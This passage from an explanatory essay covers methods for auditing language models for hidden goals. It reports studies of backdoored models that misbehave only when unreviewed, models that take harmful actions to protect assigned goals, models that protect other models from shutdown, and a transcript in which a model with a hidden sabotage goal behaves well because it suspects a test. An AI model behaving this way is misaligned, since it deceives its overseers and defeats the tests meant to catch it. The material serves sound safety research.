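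They first tried this on five models that misbehaved only when the system prompt indicated that nobody would review their responses. One left out obvious risks, and another ignored flaws in the user's reasoning. Although the training examples never mentioned the lack of review, all five models picked up their own hidden behaviour faster than clean models did. For most of the behaviours, the difference was largest when training could change 3% to 10% of the parameters, because no model learned anything with too few and every model learned the behaviour with too many.

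The test also worked on a behaviour that nobody had planted. An earlier search through many prompts had found some that made the model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B claim to have run code when it hadn't, but none that made it lash out at users or recommend hard drugs. Kane and colleagues trained the model on examples of each behaviour, changing 5% of the parameters. False claims about running code reached 64% of the level produced by full training, while the other two behaviours stayed at 0%.

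If a CoinRun agent starts to fetch coins after extra training, the training could have either revealed a goal or created one. Kane and colleagues partly address this difficulty by comparing how quickly different models learn, since a behaviour that training creates from nothing should take longer to appear. They haven't compared the method with others in a realistic audit.

The auditor's guess can be fairly loose. To test a model that opposed AI regulation, Kane and colleagues used examples that dismissed internal safety checks and argued for releasing powerful AI quickly. The model still learned faster than one without the planted behaviour. The auditor therefore needs a rough concept of the model's behaviour, but no concept of the situation that triggers it.

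### Goals that the tester assigns

Testers can also avoid some of the uncertainty about a model's goal by assigning it one. In *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (2026), Jaipersaud and Creager did this with one model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. They paired 14 goals with 18 harmful actions to make 252 conflicts. In each conflict, the model could protect its goal only by taking the harmful action, and would lose the goal if it refused.

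In the simplest version, the model chose between two labelled answers, and the researchers recorded the probability it gave each. They also asked it separately which goals mattered more and which harms were worse, and used its answers to score each goal's importance and each harm's severity. A formula that added the effects of the two scores explained 56% of the variation in conflicts that weren't used to fit it. Goals alone explained 23%, and harms alone 30%. The model evidently weighed goals against harms, and a tester could predict much of what it would choose in a new pairing.

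The presentation of a conflict made a large difference. Jaipersaud and Creager wrote 94 of the conflicts into fictional scenarios and presented them in several ways:

| How the model met the conflict | Share of runs with the harmful action |
|---|---|
| All the facts in one prompt, reply in free text | 47.8% |
| All the facts in one prompt, reply by choosing a software tool | 73.8% |
| A mailbox with the relevant messages open and the harmful option spelled out | 45.3% |
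| The same messages open, but the model had to work out the harmful option | 25.4% |
| The model had to find the messages as well | 2.8% |

In 84% of the runs behind the last figure, the model neither did the harm nor refused. In the other 16%, it chose the harm about 17% of the time, so the figure does not show that the model nearly always refuses to do harm. A tester who recorded only harmful actions could not have told refusals from runs that never reached the decision, just as a tester who only counts collected coins can fail to tell an agent that wants coins from one that runs into them.

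Adding a fictional story made the model more inclined to refuse but mostly kept the conflicts in the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.69. A short prompt could therefore still indicate which conflicts were riskiest. But it couldn't give a single rate at which the model would do harm for its goal, because that rate ranged from under 3% to nearly 74% for the same 94 conflicts, depending on how they were presented.

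### When the prompt supplies the goal

A prompt both describes a situation and gives orders, so editing it can change the goal the tester is trying to measure. Moving the coin in CoinRun avoids this problem because it doesn't tell the agent what to want. When Rajamanoharan and Nanda told the models that the shutdown took priority, they clarified the instructions but also gave the models a stronger reason to shut down. The models' compliance shows that they will adopt that priority when someone states it, but it is weaker evidence of what they would have preferred otherwise. Palisade's prompt had likewise supplied the task that its models seemed determined to finish.

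In an experiment by Jaipersaud and Creager, one word that the model hadn't chosen almost completely determined what it did next. They inserted an answer to the two-way choice, as if the model had already chosen, and then asked it to act. It took the harmful action about 98% of the time after an inserted choice of the harmful option, and about 3% of the time after an inserted refusal.

Prompts can change beliefs as well. Smith and colleagues told Google's Gemini in a system prompt that it was Qwen, another company's model. They found it very difficult to get Gemini to say otherwise, and concluded that the prompt had probably changed what the model believed about itself. If so, Gemini wasn't lying when it gave its name as Qwen. Telling it to "pretend" to be Qwen didn't have the same effect, which suggests that it wasn't simply obeying the system prompt.

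The model may not believe a more theatrical prompt at all. One scenario in an honesty test casts the model as a secret agent guarding documents under the White House, and the President asks whether there has been a breach. Gemini lied to the President, but in the style of a novel, with descriptions of its own posture. When Smith and colleagues asked Gemini who would write prompts like those in the test, it very often guessed an AI safety researcher. A lie in such a scenario may show only that the model can write a character who lies.

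A model can also behave well because it recognises that it is being tested. In a transcript from a later audit, published by Anthropic, a model wrote that its hidden goal was to sabotage the company. It then considered whether a request to release another AI model without authorisation was real or a test, and reasoned that refusing in a test might earn it more freedom for sabotage later. It refused. The refusal alone would not have distinguished it from a trustworthy model.

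One precaution is to leave the suspected goal out of the prompt. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) reports on a study in which models protected other AI models from being shut down. Dawn Song, the Berkeley computer scientist who led the study, stressed that the prompt never mentioned protecting other models. The models had an unrelated task and learned about the others from documents they came across. This rules out that they were simply obeying an instruction to protect them, but the researchers still chose the documents, and a model could treat them as the opening of a story about machines that are loyal to each other.

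Another precaution is to give the same prompts to a model that lacks the suspected goal. Before trying their training method, Kane and colleagues used ten standard attacks on their five models with hidden behaviours. Some attacks supplied the first words of the model's reply, and others asked it to speak as a different character. The attacks brought out the bad behaviour, but about as often in clean models, which had no hidden behaviours. An auditor without the clean models could easily have concluded that the attacks had revealed a hidden motive.
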